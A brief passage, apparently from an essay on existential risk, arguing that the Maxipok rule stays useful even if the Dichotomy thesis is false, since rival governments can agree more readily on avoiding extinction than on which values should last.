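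Maxipok could be a useful rule even if Dichotomy is false. Rival governments can agree that they don't want everyone to die, but will find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions should last forever.
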